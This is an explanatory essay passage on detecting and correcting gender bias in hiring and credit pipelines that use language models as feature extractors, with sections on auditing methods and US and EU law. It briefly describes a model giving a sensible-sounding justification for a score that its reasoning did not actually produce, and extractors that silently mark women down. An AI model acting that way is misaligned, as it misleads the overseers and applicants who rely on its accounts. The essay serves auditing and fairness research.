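−0.67 + 2 × 0.912 = 1.15 (to two decimal places)

The same application would therefore score 1.15 points higher if it came from a man than if it came from a woman, a gap of about a sixth of the range that contains most applicants. At b = 2.5 the gap would be 3.89 points. The researchers' direct measurements of the gap matched the formula almost perfectly. As b rose, the share of women in the admitted class fell, reaching effectively zero at b = 2.5. The average true score of the class fell too, because less qualified men displaced more qualified women.

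The formula also implies that the effects of two faults on the gap can cancel out. At b = 0.37, the labels are biased and the embeddings lack information that matters for admission, but the gap is almost exactly zero, so an auditor who ran only the correspondence test would detect neither fault.

Rubric features left almost no gap at any level of b, and the share of women in the admitted class stayed stable even when the labels were strongly biased.

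### Redaction, marginalization and combined features

Isley and colleagues compared the rubric with three other remedies. They left out erasure because it pushes selection rates towards equality.

Redaction replaced gendered words with neutral ones and names with a placeholder before the embeddings were computed. The male and female versions of an application then become the same text, so the correspondence test is certain to find no gap. But enough gender information remains after redaction (an AUC of 0.812) for the classifier to learn the bias in the labels. Suppose the embeddings imply a 60% chance of being male for the average man and 40% for the average woman. With b = 1, training on the biased labels would raise the average man's score by 0.2 points and lower the average woman's by 0.2, a gap of 0.4 points that swapping names and pronouns would not reveal.

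Marginalization leaves the features alone and changes the prediction. The model scores both versions of each application, and everyone gets a weighted average of the two:

marginalized score = w × (score as a man) + (1 − w) × (score as a woman)

The weight w is a fixed number between 0 and 1. An applicant's real name and pronouns no longer matter, because both versions count in every case. In the admissions data, this method generally worked better than the other alternatives to the rubric, but it still admitted substantially fewer women and a less academically prepared class than the rubric did.

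The likely reason is that marginalization removes every gap between the versions, including a gap that makes up for missing information. Take an application that scores 13.00 as a man's and 13.67 as a woman's when the labels are correct. With w = 0.5, it gets 13.34 (rounded) either way, so women lose about a third of a point compared with the original model and men gain the same amount. The original gap closed once the researchers added rubric features, so being female had apparently stood in for academic information that the embeddings captured poorly, and removing the gap took away credit that women on average deserved.

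Marginalization also requires a believable second version of every file. The instructions for rewriting the applications mention "her pregnancy" as a phrase with no clean male equivalent. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) describes a related method that edits texts when the model makes its predictions. In one experiment, which classified biographies as those of attorneys or paralegals, the paralegal test set contained only biographies that the editing program could turn into male, female and neutral versions, but an employer could not drop applicants whose files can't be edited this way.

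The last alternative combined the rubric with the embeddings. This closed the gap when the labels were correct, but when they were biased, the regression could infer gender from the embeddings and so learn the bias. Across the whole range of b, the rubric alone admitted the most gender-balanced class and the one with the highest true scores.

### Why more features made the predictions worse

The combined set, which contained every rubric item, predicted the biased labels more accurately than the rubric alone. But when Isley and colleagues measured errors against the original scores, the rubric alone was the most accurate.

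Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, proved when this happens. Let d be the amount by which the extra features change a person's predicted score. With enough data to estimate the averages accurately, their theorem implies that the mean squared error, measured against true quality, changes by

(average of d²) − 2 × (average of d × true quality)

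The first term always adds error. The second makes up for it only if the predictions tend to move in the right direction.

Suppose equal numbers of men and women all have the same rubric scores, and the two groups are equally good on average. The labels are 1 point too high for the men and 1 point too low for the women. A model that uses only the rubric gives everyone the same prediction, and the label errors cancel. If we add embeddings that reveal gender, the model raises the men's predictions by 1 and lowers the women's by 1. These changes are unrelated to true quality, so they increase the mean squared error against the truth by 1. The error against the biased labels falls by 1, so anyone who has only those labels would think the model had improved.

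We can make the trade-off clearer by splitting d into two parts. Let s be the part that reflects real differences in quality and t the part that reflects bias in the labels. The formula then simplifies to

change in squared error against true quality = (average of t²) − (average of s²)

Extra features help if they add more information (s) than bias (t). If s is typically 0.5 points, adding the features helps when t is 0.3 and hurts when t is 1. In the admissions study, the officers scored applications almost entirely on things the rubric covered, so s was small and even modest label bias could outweigh it. If the label errors are random noise unrelated to the features, t is zero and the usual advice to include every feature is right. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove this case separately.

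They also give a rule for single features. If, among people who are alike on the other features, a feature is related to the label in one direction and to the truth in the other, leaving it out improves predictions of the truth. Their main example is a model meant to predict crime but trained on arrests. Suppose two people have the same number of past arrests, but one lives in a more heavily policed area. That person has probably committed fewer crimes, since it takes fewer crimes to build up the same record where there are more police, but is more likely to be arrested again. If neighbourhood has little effect of its own on crime, a model trained on arrests will use it in the wrong direction.

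Using this rule requires knowing how the feature relates to the truth, which the labels don't show. The researchers had records of 25,918 felony arrests but no measure of actual crime, so they simulated crime under a range of assumptions. Leaving out the neighbourhood feature helped under some assumptions and hurt under others.

The evidence from health care is stronger because the data measure need as well as spending. In a preprint, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues (2023) trained two models to predict patients' future medical costs, then used the predictions to choose patients for a program of extra care. One model used 150 features, and the other used 128, leaving out past costs, age, sex and race. They defined high need as having at least three chronic diseases in the following year. At every program size, they enrolled more high-need patients and more Black patients when they used the smaller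 model. The records were synthetic versions of real ones, released to protect privacy, but the relationship between cost and need came from the original data.

The smaller health model and the admissions rubric both leave out features that help predict the label but carry little information about the quality of interest. The theorem doesn't identify these features. Isley and colleagues have experts list what should count, instead of estimating how each feature relates to the quality's true value, which nobody has recorded.

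### How far the admissions result carries

The study's measure of quality favours the rubric. Isley and colleagues built the rubric by reading the officers' guidelines, watching them evaluate applications and joining committee discussions, then judged every method by the officers' scores. If the officers had undervalued some kinds of applicant, a rubric model would have reproduced the error and the researchers would have counted this as accuracy. The rubric also did best when they compared the admitted classes by grades and test scores, but grades were on the rubric, so they are not an independent check.

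Only part of the rubric's advantage comes from controlling bias, because it admitted a better class than the embeddings did even without planted bias. The rubric contained more academic information, and the regression on the embeddings' 1,000 unnamed numbers had only 1,112 applications to learn from. A more informative embedding might narrow the difference in quality, although it would probably reveal gender just as clearly.

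The planted bias was simpler than real prejudice is likely to be. It depended only on gender and random noise, so a woman with a degree in economics lost as much on average as a woman with a degree in literature. A real evaluator might doubt women only in quantitative subjects, or look down on careers in which women are common. That kind of bias is tied to items on the rubric, so the classifier learns it as part of their weights. Lawyers call the result disparate impact, where a neutral rule disadvantages one group. Isley and colleagues acknowledge the problem but argue that restricting the model to relevant factors limits the damage. The stable share of women supports this for their data, but is weaker evidence that it would hold for a rubric with fewer grades and more items about career choices.

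The letter ratings left more room for judgement than the rubric's mostly factual items, but the correspondence test changed only explicit references to the applicant's gender. If referees call men brilliant and women hard-working, both versions of a letter will keep the same adjective. An extractor that rates the letter accurately will then pass on the referee's bias, and the test will show no gap. The study also covered only one program and differences between men and women. Cues to race or class may be harder to swap, since they can appear throughout an applicant's history.

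Isley and colleagues point out two drawbacks of the approach. Writing a good rubric takes time and expertise, and people had to review cases where the language model's scores disagreed with human ones. A rubric that excludes group membership also rules out using that information where it may be justified. For example, some medical risks differ between groups, and a policymaker may want to consider group membership to address past discrimination.

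### Experts and language models as authors of the rubric

Having a language model write the rubric would save much of this labour. In the system by Butler and colleagues, which chose features for accuracy, Claude Haiku 4.5 first proposed ten yes/no features from a description of the task and some labelled examples. In each of up to 15 rounds, it then received a list of the logistic regression's mistakes, how often each feature was present in each class, and how much accuracy changed when the researchers removed each feature. It had to keep the features marked essential and replace those marked unnecessary. The system kept a new rubric only if it predicted the labels better in cross-validation, which tests a model on parts of the training data that it did not learn from.

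This search raised accuracy on credit risk from 65.3% to 69.0%, and on recognising emotions in online comments from 34.7% to 41.0%. Accuracy on news topics fell from 82.7% to 81.3%. The credit result is uncertain because the test sets were small and the first rubric's accuracy varied by several points between them.

The procedure does not distinguish relevant features from proxies. Suppose a company's managers have long favoured men, and the language model proposes "played for a rugby team" as a feature. If that feature predicts past hiring decisions, removing it lowers accuracy, so the search marks it as essential. By the theorem on extra features, adding a feature reduces squared error against the labels by the average of (s + t)², so bias in the labels can lead the search to keep a feature as easily as real information can. A person who writes the rubric can leave out rugby because it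 has nothing to do with the job.

The instructions to the language model favoured concrete features, such as specific words, phrases or names, and ruled out subjective judgement. This should leave the extractor less room to treat similar people differently. It does not protect against proxies, because a concrete feature can still be one, as the word "women's" was in Amazon's system. One of the ten final credit features combined a short credit history with several recently opened accounts. Young people and recent immigrants are more likely to have short histories, so this feature could be a proxy for age or nationality even if it also reflects a real risk of default.

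Experts don't always choose good features either. The admissions rubric included the rank of applicants' previous institutions, which staff considered relevant. But rank can also reflect family wealth and nationality, and an extractor that records it correctly would pass this information on to the classifier. An expert's list still has an advantage because someone has to defend each item as a reason for admission, whereas an accuracy-guided search tests only whether an item predicts past decisions.

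Neither study compares an expert's rubric with a model's on the same applicants, so we don't know how much the difference matters in practice. A cautious compromise would be to have the model propose items from the job description alone and let experts delete those that shouldn't count. This would keep the managers' past decisions from affecting the list, though the model's own assumptions still could.

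### Switching off features after training

Designers can also remove features from a trained classifier once they know which ones it uses. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method, SHIFT, that does this inside the language model. It uses sparse autoencoders, networks that convert a model's internal activity into a much longer list of features, most of which are zero for any given text. People can often tell what a feature represents by reading the texts that activate it most strongly.

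One test of SHIFT used an extreme case taken from the *Bias in Bios* biographies. The training set contained only male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted profession perfectly. A linear classifier trained on the internal activity of Pythia-70M, a very small language model, then classified a set with equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. It got the profession right 61.9% of the time, while its answers matched the person's gender (professor for men, nurse for women) 87.4% of the time. It was therefore right about nearly all the male professors and female nurses but only about a quarter of the female professors and male nurses.

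The researchers identified the 67 internal features that most influenced the classifier. A person inspected each one and judged 55 to be irrelevant to profession, such as features that promoted female-associated words in women's biographies. Setting these 55 to zero raised accuracy on profession to 88.5% and lowered the match with gender to 54.0%, where 50% would mean no relation. The main attraction of the method is that the researchers used no labelled examples of female professors or male nurses. An employer whose past hires in some job are all men would similarly have no examples of women in that job.

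Retraining the classifier after the removal raised accuracy to 93.1% and lowered the match with gender to 52.0%. This differs from the experiment on photographs of activities, where a retrained classifier seemed to find gender information in the remaining concepts. Gender still predicted every training label in the SHIFT experiment, so the classifier could have relearned to use it. The results may differ because the photographs had nearly 2,000 overlapping concepts and the researchers removed only a few dozen, whereas SHIFT removed most of the features that the classifier had relied on.

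Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, retrained the sparse autoencoders on text similar to the biographies, so that they would represent rarer concepts. Using the retrained autoencoders in SHIFT raised accuracy for the worst-classified group by 12.5%. But Muhamed et al. chose the features automatically, using the gender labels in a balanced dataset, instead of relying on human judgement. The improvement therefore depended on the kind of data that SHIFT was designed to do without.

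*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses a faster method, CircuitLasso, to find the features. It fits a linear model that gives most features a weight of zero, and a person then inspects those with the largest weights. Excluding human inspection, CircuitLasso took 107 seconds on Google's Gemma 2 model with 9 billion parameters, compared with 908 seconds for SHIFT. The table shows accuracy on profession, followed by how well the classifier predicts gender, both in percent.

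| Classifier | Pythia-70M | Gemma 2, 2 billion | Gemma 2, 9 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before removal | 61.9 / 87.4 | 69.6 / 79.5 | 70.8 / 78.2 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 / 54.0 | 72.8 / 51.6 | 77.1 / 52.8 |
| SHIFT, retrained | 93.1 / 52.0 | 94.2 / 52.4 | 96.0 / 51.3 |
| CircuitLasso | 90.5 / 50.1 | 77.5 / 50.7 | 81.5 / 50.3 |
| CircuitLasso, retrained | 94.2 / 50.6 | 95.1 / 52.8 | 96.9 / 50.5 |
| Named concepts only | 83.3 / 60.1 | 90.1 / 50.2 | 94.7 / 50.0 |

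Removing the features nearly eliminated the link with gender in all three models. In the two Gemma models, however, accuracy on profession stayed between 73% and 82% until the researchers retrained the classifier. The old weights had probably relied too heavily on gender to work well with the remaining features. With SHIFT on the smaller Gemma model, accuracy for the worst-classified group was 43.7% before retraining, a problem that a test of only the link with gender would have missed. Retraining raised it to 92.4%.

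The method in the last row chooses the features in advance. It scores each biography on a set of named concepts and trains the classifier on those scores alone. On the larger Gemma model, it came within about two points of the best trimmed classifier, with no remaining link to gender. Choosing features beforehand may therefore work nearly as well as editing the model's internals, at least for a task as simple as separating professors from nurses.

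Trimming also requires access to the language model's internal activity, which companies that sell access to their models usually don't provide. The autoencoders in the original study also missed 1% to 15% of the variation in that activity, which could include information about gender. More importantly for hiring, the training labels in all these experiments were correct. Everyone labelled a nurse was a nurse, and the only problem was that all of them were women. If managers had rejected qualified women, retraining on the remaining features would still fit the classifier to those decisions.

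## What readable weights show and what they hide

Choosing and deleting features works best when people can see what each feature contributes to the decision. In a logistic regression with named features, they can read this from the weights. Butler and colleagues write that regulators in finance and health care already accept inspecting the weights as a sufficient explanation. But the weights explain only how the classifier combines the language model's scores, not how the model produced those scores.

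### One rejected application

Suppose the extractor gives an applicant 4 for experience, 3 for clarity and 2 for leadership, and the employer interviews everyone who scores at least 3.6. The table compares her points (each score times its weight) with the average for applicants who barely passed.

| Feature | Her score | Weight | Her points | Average points at the cut-off | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
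| Experience | 4 | 0.5 | 2.00 | 1.90 | +0.10 |
| Clarity | 3 | 0.3 | 0.90 | 1.05 | −0.15 |
| Leadership | 2 | 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.65 | −0.25 |
| Total | | | 3.30 | 3.60 | −0.30 |

She missed the cut-off by 0.3 points, and her leadership score lowered her total the most. With a 4 for leadership she would have scored 3.7 and got an interview. This is an exact account of what the classifier did, and anyone can check the arithmetic.

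The table doesn't show why she got a 2, and several explanations would produce the same table. The extractor may have found little evidence of leadership, or it may have missed a sentence about managing a team. It may also have scored her lower because of her name, or because an obscure employer weakened its overall assessment of her.

The employer could ask the language model to justify the score, but Butler and colleagues point out that a model's written reasoning does not necessarily reflect how it reached its answer. The model could produce a sensible explanation that a score of 2 reflects thin evidence of leadership, even if the score would have been 3 had the applicant had a different name.

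Even the weights are easy to misread. Experience has the largest weight, but if most applicants have similar experience, it does little to separate them. Suppose experience scores typically differ from the average by 0.2 and leadership scores by 1. After weighting, these differences change an applicant's total by 0.1 points for experience and 0.2 for leadership, so leadership has more influence on who gets an interview.

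A weight can also be wrong but look plausible. A negative weight on membership of a women's organisation would alarm most readers. But in the earlier public service example, biased labels lowered the weight from 0.5 to 0.32, which still looks like a reasonable reward.

### The case for simple models

Rudin (2019) made the best-known case for readable models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. Rudin objected to keeping a complex model and adding a second model to explain it. The second model must be wrong in some cases, because if it always matched the original, the original would be unnecessary.

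Rudin also argued that, contrary to common belief, simple models are often about as accurate as complex ones when the data consist of meaningful features. In one example, a short list of rules based on age, sex and number of past offences predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary tool used in US courts. COMPAS can draw on more than 100 pieces of information, and a typing error in one of them may affect a defendant's score without anyone noticing.

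This is a good argument for using logistic regression instead of a neural network as the second stage, but a weaker one for calling the whole pipeline interpretable. A court can look up someone's age or past offences, whereas the leadership score has to come from a language model, which is at least as opaque as the models Rudin wanted to replace.

Readable models are most useful to applicants when the features are facts. If an employer rejects someone wrongly recorded as having no nursing licence, the applicant can produce the licence, and the employer can correct the entry and rerun the formula. Many of the features in the credit-risk experiment were factual in this way. An applicant who scores 2 for leadership can also point to evidence the extractor overlooked, but no document can settle whether the score should be 2 or 3.

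People can also delete a feature whose weight makes no sense. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes models that predicted which pneumonia patients would die. The models learned that asthma lowered the risk. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but hospitals had treated patients with asthma so intensively that fewer of them died. Using the prediction to decide whom to send home could have killed people. In a readable model, doctors could see the asthma term and remove it.

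In that case, the patients' asthma records were correct, and the mistake was in how the model related asthma to death. A weight represents that relationship, so readable weights are well suited to revealing such mistakes. They are much less useful when the feature itself is wrong. If an extractor had missed asthma more often in the notes of one group, the doctors could not have discovered this from the asthma term.

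### Fairwashing

The readable rules in the fairwashing experiments by Aïvodji and colleagues could make an unfair model look acceptable. Suppose an unfair model approves 45 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women. A list of rules gives the same answers, except that it rejects five of the approved men and approves five of the rejected women. The rules match the model's decisions in 95% of cases, but the gap in approval rates between men and women falls from 15 percentage points to 5. A company could publish the rules as an explanation and keep using the unfair model.

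Misleading explanations can also persuade people with relevant training. In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020) showed explanations of a bail-decision model to people with a background in law. The model used race and gender, but participants were far more willing to trust it when the explanation left these out and listed more acceptable features instead.

These studies concern explanations of a separate, hidden model. In a two-stage pipeline, the published regression itself makes the decisions, and its feature names are more likely to mislead than its weights. For example, if a score called "clarity" contains information about sex, a decision based partly on sex, which is forbidden, will appear to be based on clarity.

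An employer could also do this on purpose by adding a feature called "commitment" and instructing the extractor to lower the score for any gap in employment. This would disadvantage many women who had taken time off to raise children. The published formula would show a modest positive weight on commitment, and someone would have to read the instructions or test the extractor to discover what the score measured.

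### Whether people notice mistakes

Showing people how a model works can make them worse at noticing its mistakes. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) describes experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. The model gave everyone the same predictions, but only some participants could see its weights.

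People who saw the weights of a model with two features could better anticipate its predictions, but they did not follow those predictions more closely. People who saw a model's weights were also less able to spot and correct its large mistakes, such as badly overvaluing an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The researchers suspect that the extra information overloaded them.

Experts also have trouble interpreting models. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, studied how data scientists used a readable model and a popular explanation tool. Many trusted the results too much, and few could accurately describe what the charts showed.

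None of these experiments used features scored by a language model, so they are only indirect evidence about the two-stage pipeline. The apartment study may understate the problem, because its participants had correct facts about each apartment, and one bedroom with three bathrooms is visibly odd. An incorrect leadership score of 2 would look ordinary, and a reviewer who sees only the scores has nothing to check it against.

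### Reasons for refusing credit

In the United States, lenders must be able to give rejected applicants the main reasons for the decision. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) requires this, and also bans discrimination by race, sex, age and some other characteristics. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* quotes the reasons Congress had in mind in 1976, all of which applicants could check for themselves: living in an area only briefly, a recent change of job, and too much existing debt.

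The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) writes the detailed rules. Its *Comment for 1002.9* requires a lender that uses a scoring system to name factors it actually scored, even ones that would puzzle an applicant, such as the age of a car. But the lender "need not describe how or why a factor adversely affected an applicant". It can write "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short. It can choose which factors to name by finding those on which the applicant scored furthest below people who only just passed, as in the table above.

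Suppose a lender used the same design for small-business loans and scored applicants on leadership and the clarity of their business plans. It could satisfy these rules by naming "leadership" and "clarity of business plan". Applicants would not learn how the language model arrived at either score, so bias in its scoring would probably stay hidden.

The requirement that the reasons "accurately describe" the factors may leave room for a challenge, because "clarity" doesn't accurately describe a score that partly measures sex. But the commentary doesn't discuss factors scored by a model, and neither the applicant nor the lender would know about the problem unless somebody tested the extractor.

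The rules favour named features over embeddings, because a lender can't give "entry 212" as an understandable reason. In a 2022 circular, the CFPB warned lenders that using a complex algorithm did not excuse them from giving specific reasons. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists that circular among many it withdrew on 12 May 2025, but the regulation still requires lenders to give reasons.

### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

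US law distinguishes disparate treatment, which means treating people differently because of their group, from disparate impact, which occurs when a neutral rule harms one group more than others. Disparate impact can be unlawful even if nobody intended the harm, unless the rule has a good enough justification. The Supreme Court accepted disparate impact claims in employment in *Griggs v. Duke Power* in 1971.

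An extractor that lowers a score because of a woman's name resembles disparate treatment, while a classifier that undervalues public service is closer to disparate impact. Isley and colleagues expect rubrics to protect people much better against disparate treatment than against disparate impact.

Protection against disparate impact in lending has recently weakened. From 1977, the regulation under ECOA stated that Congress had intended an "effects test" (another name for disparate impact). The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a final rule published on 22 April, removed this statement and added that the Act does not provide for such a test. Neutral criteria now break the rule only if they are proxies that someone designed or applied with intent to help or harm a protected group. The change took effect on 21 July, according to *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity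 Act Protections*, an article from the National Consumer Law Center, which opposes the change.

The CFPB mainly argues that the employment law in *Griggs* bans practices that "otherwise adversely affect" people, while ECOA has no similar phrase about effects. It also fears that lenders worried about liability would consider race or sex when they design their policies. Most of the roughly 64,500 public comments opposed the change. Opponents cited congressional reports from the 1970s that endorsed looking at effects, and many argued that claims based on effects matter especially for AI models, where intent is hard to prove. The Supreme Court has never decided whether ECOA allows these claims.

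The opponents' point about proof is important for the two-stage pipeline. Under an effects test, rejected applicants could cite a gap in approval rates and press the lender to justify its policy, without first knowing how the extractor worked. Under the new rule, they need evidence of different treatment or of intent. It is unclear how the rule applies to an extractor that marks women down although nobody meant it to.

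The CFPB's commentary also assumes that scoring systems generally "treat all applicants objectively", and that disparate treatment could arise when a lender combines them with individual discretion. Apart from age, a lender can't use a protected characteristic as a variable in such a system. This reasoning fits a formula based on income and debts. When a language model extracts the features, it exercises much of that discretion in producing the scores, and it can read an applicant's name even though sex is not a variable in the formula.

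A lender could look for this bias by swapping names in its own files. Since 1996, ECOA has let lenders keep the results of qualifying self-tests confidential if they correct any likely violations. This gives lenders a reason to look for bias in an extractor, but applicants may never learn the results.

People can still bring disparate-impact claims under other laws, including the Fair Housing Act for mortgages, federal employment law and some state laws. But federal enforcement has declined more widely. *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (Berry, 2026) reported in August that the Federal Trade Commission had also stopped pursuing such claims.

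The new lending rule may not last. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued over it on 29 October (Rouzer 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). Their lawsuit was the second challenge to the rule, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*. Neither case appears to have produced a ruling yet.

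### New York City's bias audits

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to get an independent audit every year and publish a summary. The audit covers the tool's outcomes, not the reasons for them. The auditor calculates an impact ratio by dividing each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. For tools that give scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of the group that scores above the median. The auditor compares groups by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by combinations of these.

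An impact ratio can give the wrong impression of an extractor. In the first section's table of hypothetical systems, the equally accurate system has a ratio of 0.53 (24% divided by 45%), while the system with separate cut-offs has a ratio of 1, even though changing a name could change its decisions. Auditors often compare the ratio with 0.8, a benchmark from 1978 federal guidelines, but the city's law sets no pass mark.

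The audit covers the tool's final output, not separate scores for clarity or leadership. Bias in the extractor would affect the result only if it changed the gap in outcomes, and even then readers could not identify the cause from the ratio.

Few employers seem to publish the audits. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) cites a 2024 study which found that 5% of the employers covered by the law had posted one, and that 96% of the posted audits reported passing ratios. Employers with poor results may be less likely to publish them, so the 96% figure is weak evidence that most tools are fair.

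### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to requiring checks on the extractor. It classifies systems that evaluate job applicants or individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk. Their providers must manage risks, examine their data for biases that could lead to discrimination, document how the system works, allow for human oversight and monitor the system after release. These duties apply to the whole system, so a provider that tested only the regression would leave out the extractor, the part most likely to treat similar people differently.

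A company that sold only the extractor probably couldn't avoid these duties, even though scoring CVs for another program or person to use could be described as merely preparing for a human assessment. The Act, as adopted in 2024, exempts some systems that do this, but not if they profile people. Scoring someone's leadership from a CV probably counts as profiling, because it uses personal data to evaluate a person automatically.

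The Act is more likely than the American rules to expose extractor bias, but the provider would usually find out first, followed perhaps by a regulator. Rejected applicants can ask for an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. An employer might answer with the features and weights, but these would not explain why the applicant scored 2 for leadership. The employer may not be able to say more, since vendors often keep their methods secret. Galdón-Clavell found that Barcelona's public employment agency could not see how its vendor's platform matched candidates to jobs.

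The duties for these high-risk systems are also not yet in force. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but Galdón-Clavell reports that a simplification package agreed in May postponed them to 2 December 2027. Until then, applicants in the EU must rely on older equality and data-protection laws, which don't specifically require anyone to test whether a language model gives similar people similar scores.

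## Auditing each stage and correcting what is found

An organisation can test its extractor even if no law requires it. It makes sense to test the stages in pipeline order, because errors in the text affect the features, and errors in the features affect the weights and decisions. The repair also depends on the stage where the problem began. For example, a gap in interview rates could come from truncated files, a biased clarity score or prejudiced labels.

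| Step | Data needed | Statistic |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Original files, the exact text sent to the extractor, group labels | Share of each file that gets through, by group |
| Feature shifts | Two versions of each file that differ only in cues to group | Average difference in each feature |
| Feature errors | A random sample scored by people, group labels | Average of model score minus human score, by group |
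| Probe | Features, group labels | Accuracy at predicting the group, compared with shuffled labels |
| Weights | The classifier and the features it receives | Each weight times the difference in its feature |
| Decisions | Decisions, group labels, true outcomes if known | Selection rates and error rates, by group |

### Text and feature shifts

Text can be lost before it reaches the extractor. Software may fail to read part of a scanned page, a program may cut long files to a fixed length, or one language model may summarise a file for another. The auditor measures what share of each file survives and compares the shares across groups. Equal shares don't prove that the groups lost equally important text. A program that keeps only the first two pages may remove an old summer job from one CV and the only relevant job from another, depending on the order in which people list their jobs.

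The next step is a correspondence test on the features. It needs no information about anyone's real group, because the auditor creates both versions of each file. Scoring some files twice shows how much the scores vary when nothing has changed. The auditor also has to allow for the number of tests, since about one in 20 unbiased features will look biased at the usual 5% threshold.

A pass applies only to the cues and kinds of file that the auditor tried. If both versions of a file have the same wording, the test can't detect a penalty for dialect. The average shift can be zero when shifts in opposite directions cancel out, so the auditor should also count how many pairs changed.

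### Feature errors and hidden group information

To find out which scores are right, the auditor needs people to score a sample of real files on the same rubric, without seeing names or the model's scores. The auditor then subtracts the human score from the model's score for each file and averages the differences within each group. If the model's clarity scores for women average 0.2 below the human scores and its scores for men match, the extractor has a gap of 0.2.

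Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren (2026), in *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation*, advise researchers to keep such a sample separate from any examples used to write the prompt, and to include enough cases from each subgroup they plan to compare. The guide also allows researchers to save time by having a strong language model draft the reference labels for people to check. I would avoid this in a bias audit, because people who see a plausible score of 3 may accept it when they would have given a 4 themselves.

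Comparing errors at different levels of quality requires two human scores for each file. Human scores contain random error, so files with low human scores include many that the grader marked too harshly. The model will then seem to score weak applicants too high even if it doesn't. Sunkavalli avoided this by sorting essays by one grader's scores and measuring the models' errors against another grader's scores.

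An extractor can match human scores perfectly and still be unfair, because the human graders and the model may share a bias. If both mark women down by 0.2, comparing their scores won't reveal it. Hiding names from the graders helps, but they can still react to dialect or to the name of a university.

A probe tests whether the features together reveal group membership. Its accuracy means little without a baseline, because if 90% of applicants are men, a probe that always predicts "man" is 90% accurate. To get a baseline, the auditor shuffles the group labels at random among the applicants, retrains the probe and records its accuracy, then repeats this many times. The shuffled labels have no connection to the features, so these results show how accurate the probe can be by chance. The smallest possible p-value depends on the number of shuffles. It is 1/51, or about 0.02, with 50 shuffles and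 0.001 with 999.

As with embeddings, a probe that does no better on the real labels than on shuffled ones may be too weak to detect the information, and a probe that does better doesn't show that the classifier uses it.

### Weights and decisions

The earlier formula, which multiplies each feature's shift by its weight, also works for differences between real groups. Suppose men average 0.3 points more than women on clarity, which has a weight of 0.3. Clarity then adds 0.09 to the gap between men's and women's final scores. If changing names and pronouns shifts clarity by 0.2, those cues account for 0.06 of that 0.09. The remaining 0.03 may reflect real differences in writing, or cues that the test left unchanged.

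Sensible weights don't prove that the labels were fair, as the public service example showed.

Finally, the auditor compares selection rates and error rates across groups. Calculating selection rates requires only the decisions and each person's group, but calculating error rates also requires the true outcome, which an employer usually knows only for the people it hired. Similar rates don't prove that the earlier stages are sound, because a biased score can cancel a biased weight. The sample may also have been too small to detect a difference.

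### A video classifier with few errors to compare

Subasi and Chudziak (2026), in *Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?*, show how serious the problem of small samples can be. They audited MTikGuard, a published classifier that flags harmful TikTok videos, and compared languages rather than demographic groups. One neural network encodes the video frames, another encodes the speech and on-screen text, and a final layer combines the two, so the system isn't a prompted extractor. Subasi and Chudziak rebuilt it from its published description and tested it on 790 clips: 482 in Vietnamese, 234 in English and 74 whose language the software could not identify.

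The system keeps only the first 64 tokens (words or fragments of words) of each clip's text. The median Vietnamese clip kept 57.4% of its text and the median English clip 76.2%. The difference was narrowly significant after correcting for the number of tests (p = 0.042). Subasi and Chudziak attribute it to how the model splits Vietnamese, which took 6.9% more tokens per character than English. That can explain only part of the difference, since 6.9% more tokens would lower 76.2% to about 71%. The Vietnamese texts were probably longer too, although the test for a difference in length was not significant.

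A probe on the text network's output identified the language group with an F1 score of 0.71, compared with 0.30 for shuffled labels. A probe on the video network's output scored 0.34, about the same as its shuffled baseline of 0.33. The text result is unsurprising, because a network that processes several languages almost inevitably encodes which language its input is in.

The evidence from the classifier's decisions was inconclusive. The classifier wrongly flagged 2 of the 12 harmless clips in an unidentified language (16.7%) and 4 of the 46 in English (8.7%). The gap of 7.97 points is far from statistically significant (p = 0.59). If the classifier had passed one more of the 12 clips, their false-positive rate would have been 8.3%, slightly below the English rate. The rate for Vietnamese was 9.9%, close to that for English.

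Statistical power is the chance that a test will detect a gap of a given size if the gap is real. Here it was about 11%. It would have reached the usual target of 80% if the false-positive rate for the unidentified clips had been around 45% to 50%. Power was low because a false-positive rate is calculated only from harmless clips, so this comparison used just 58 of the 790 clips the classifier processed.

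Hiring audits have the same problem. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true-positive rates of 80% and 70%, an auditor needs about 290 qualified applicants from each group. If only a fifth of a group's applicants are qualified, the auditor needs about 1,450 applicants from it. A correspondence test can detect a shift of 0.2 in a clarity score with about 50 pairs of files, assuming the differences within pairs have a standard deviation of 0.5. It needs fewer files because it can use every applicant's file, a score gives more information than a yes or no, and comparing each file with an altered copy of itself removes the differences between applicants.

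Subasi and Chudziak's results therefore don't show that the classifier treats languages equally. The results also don't show that the token limit harmed anyone, because the final decision may not depend much on the missing text. Retraining the system with a higher limit would help settle this, but Subasi and Chudziak didn't do that.

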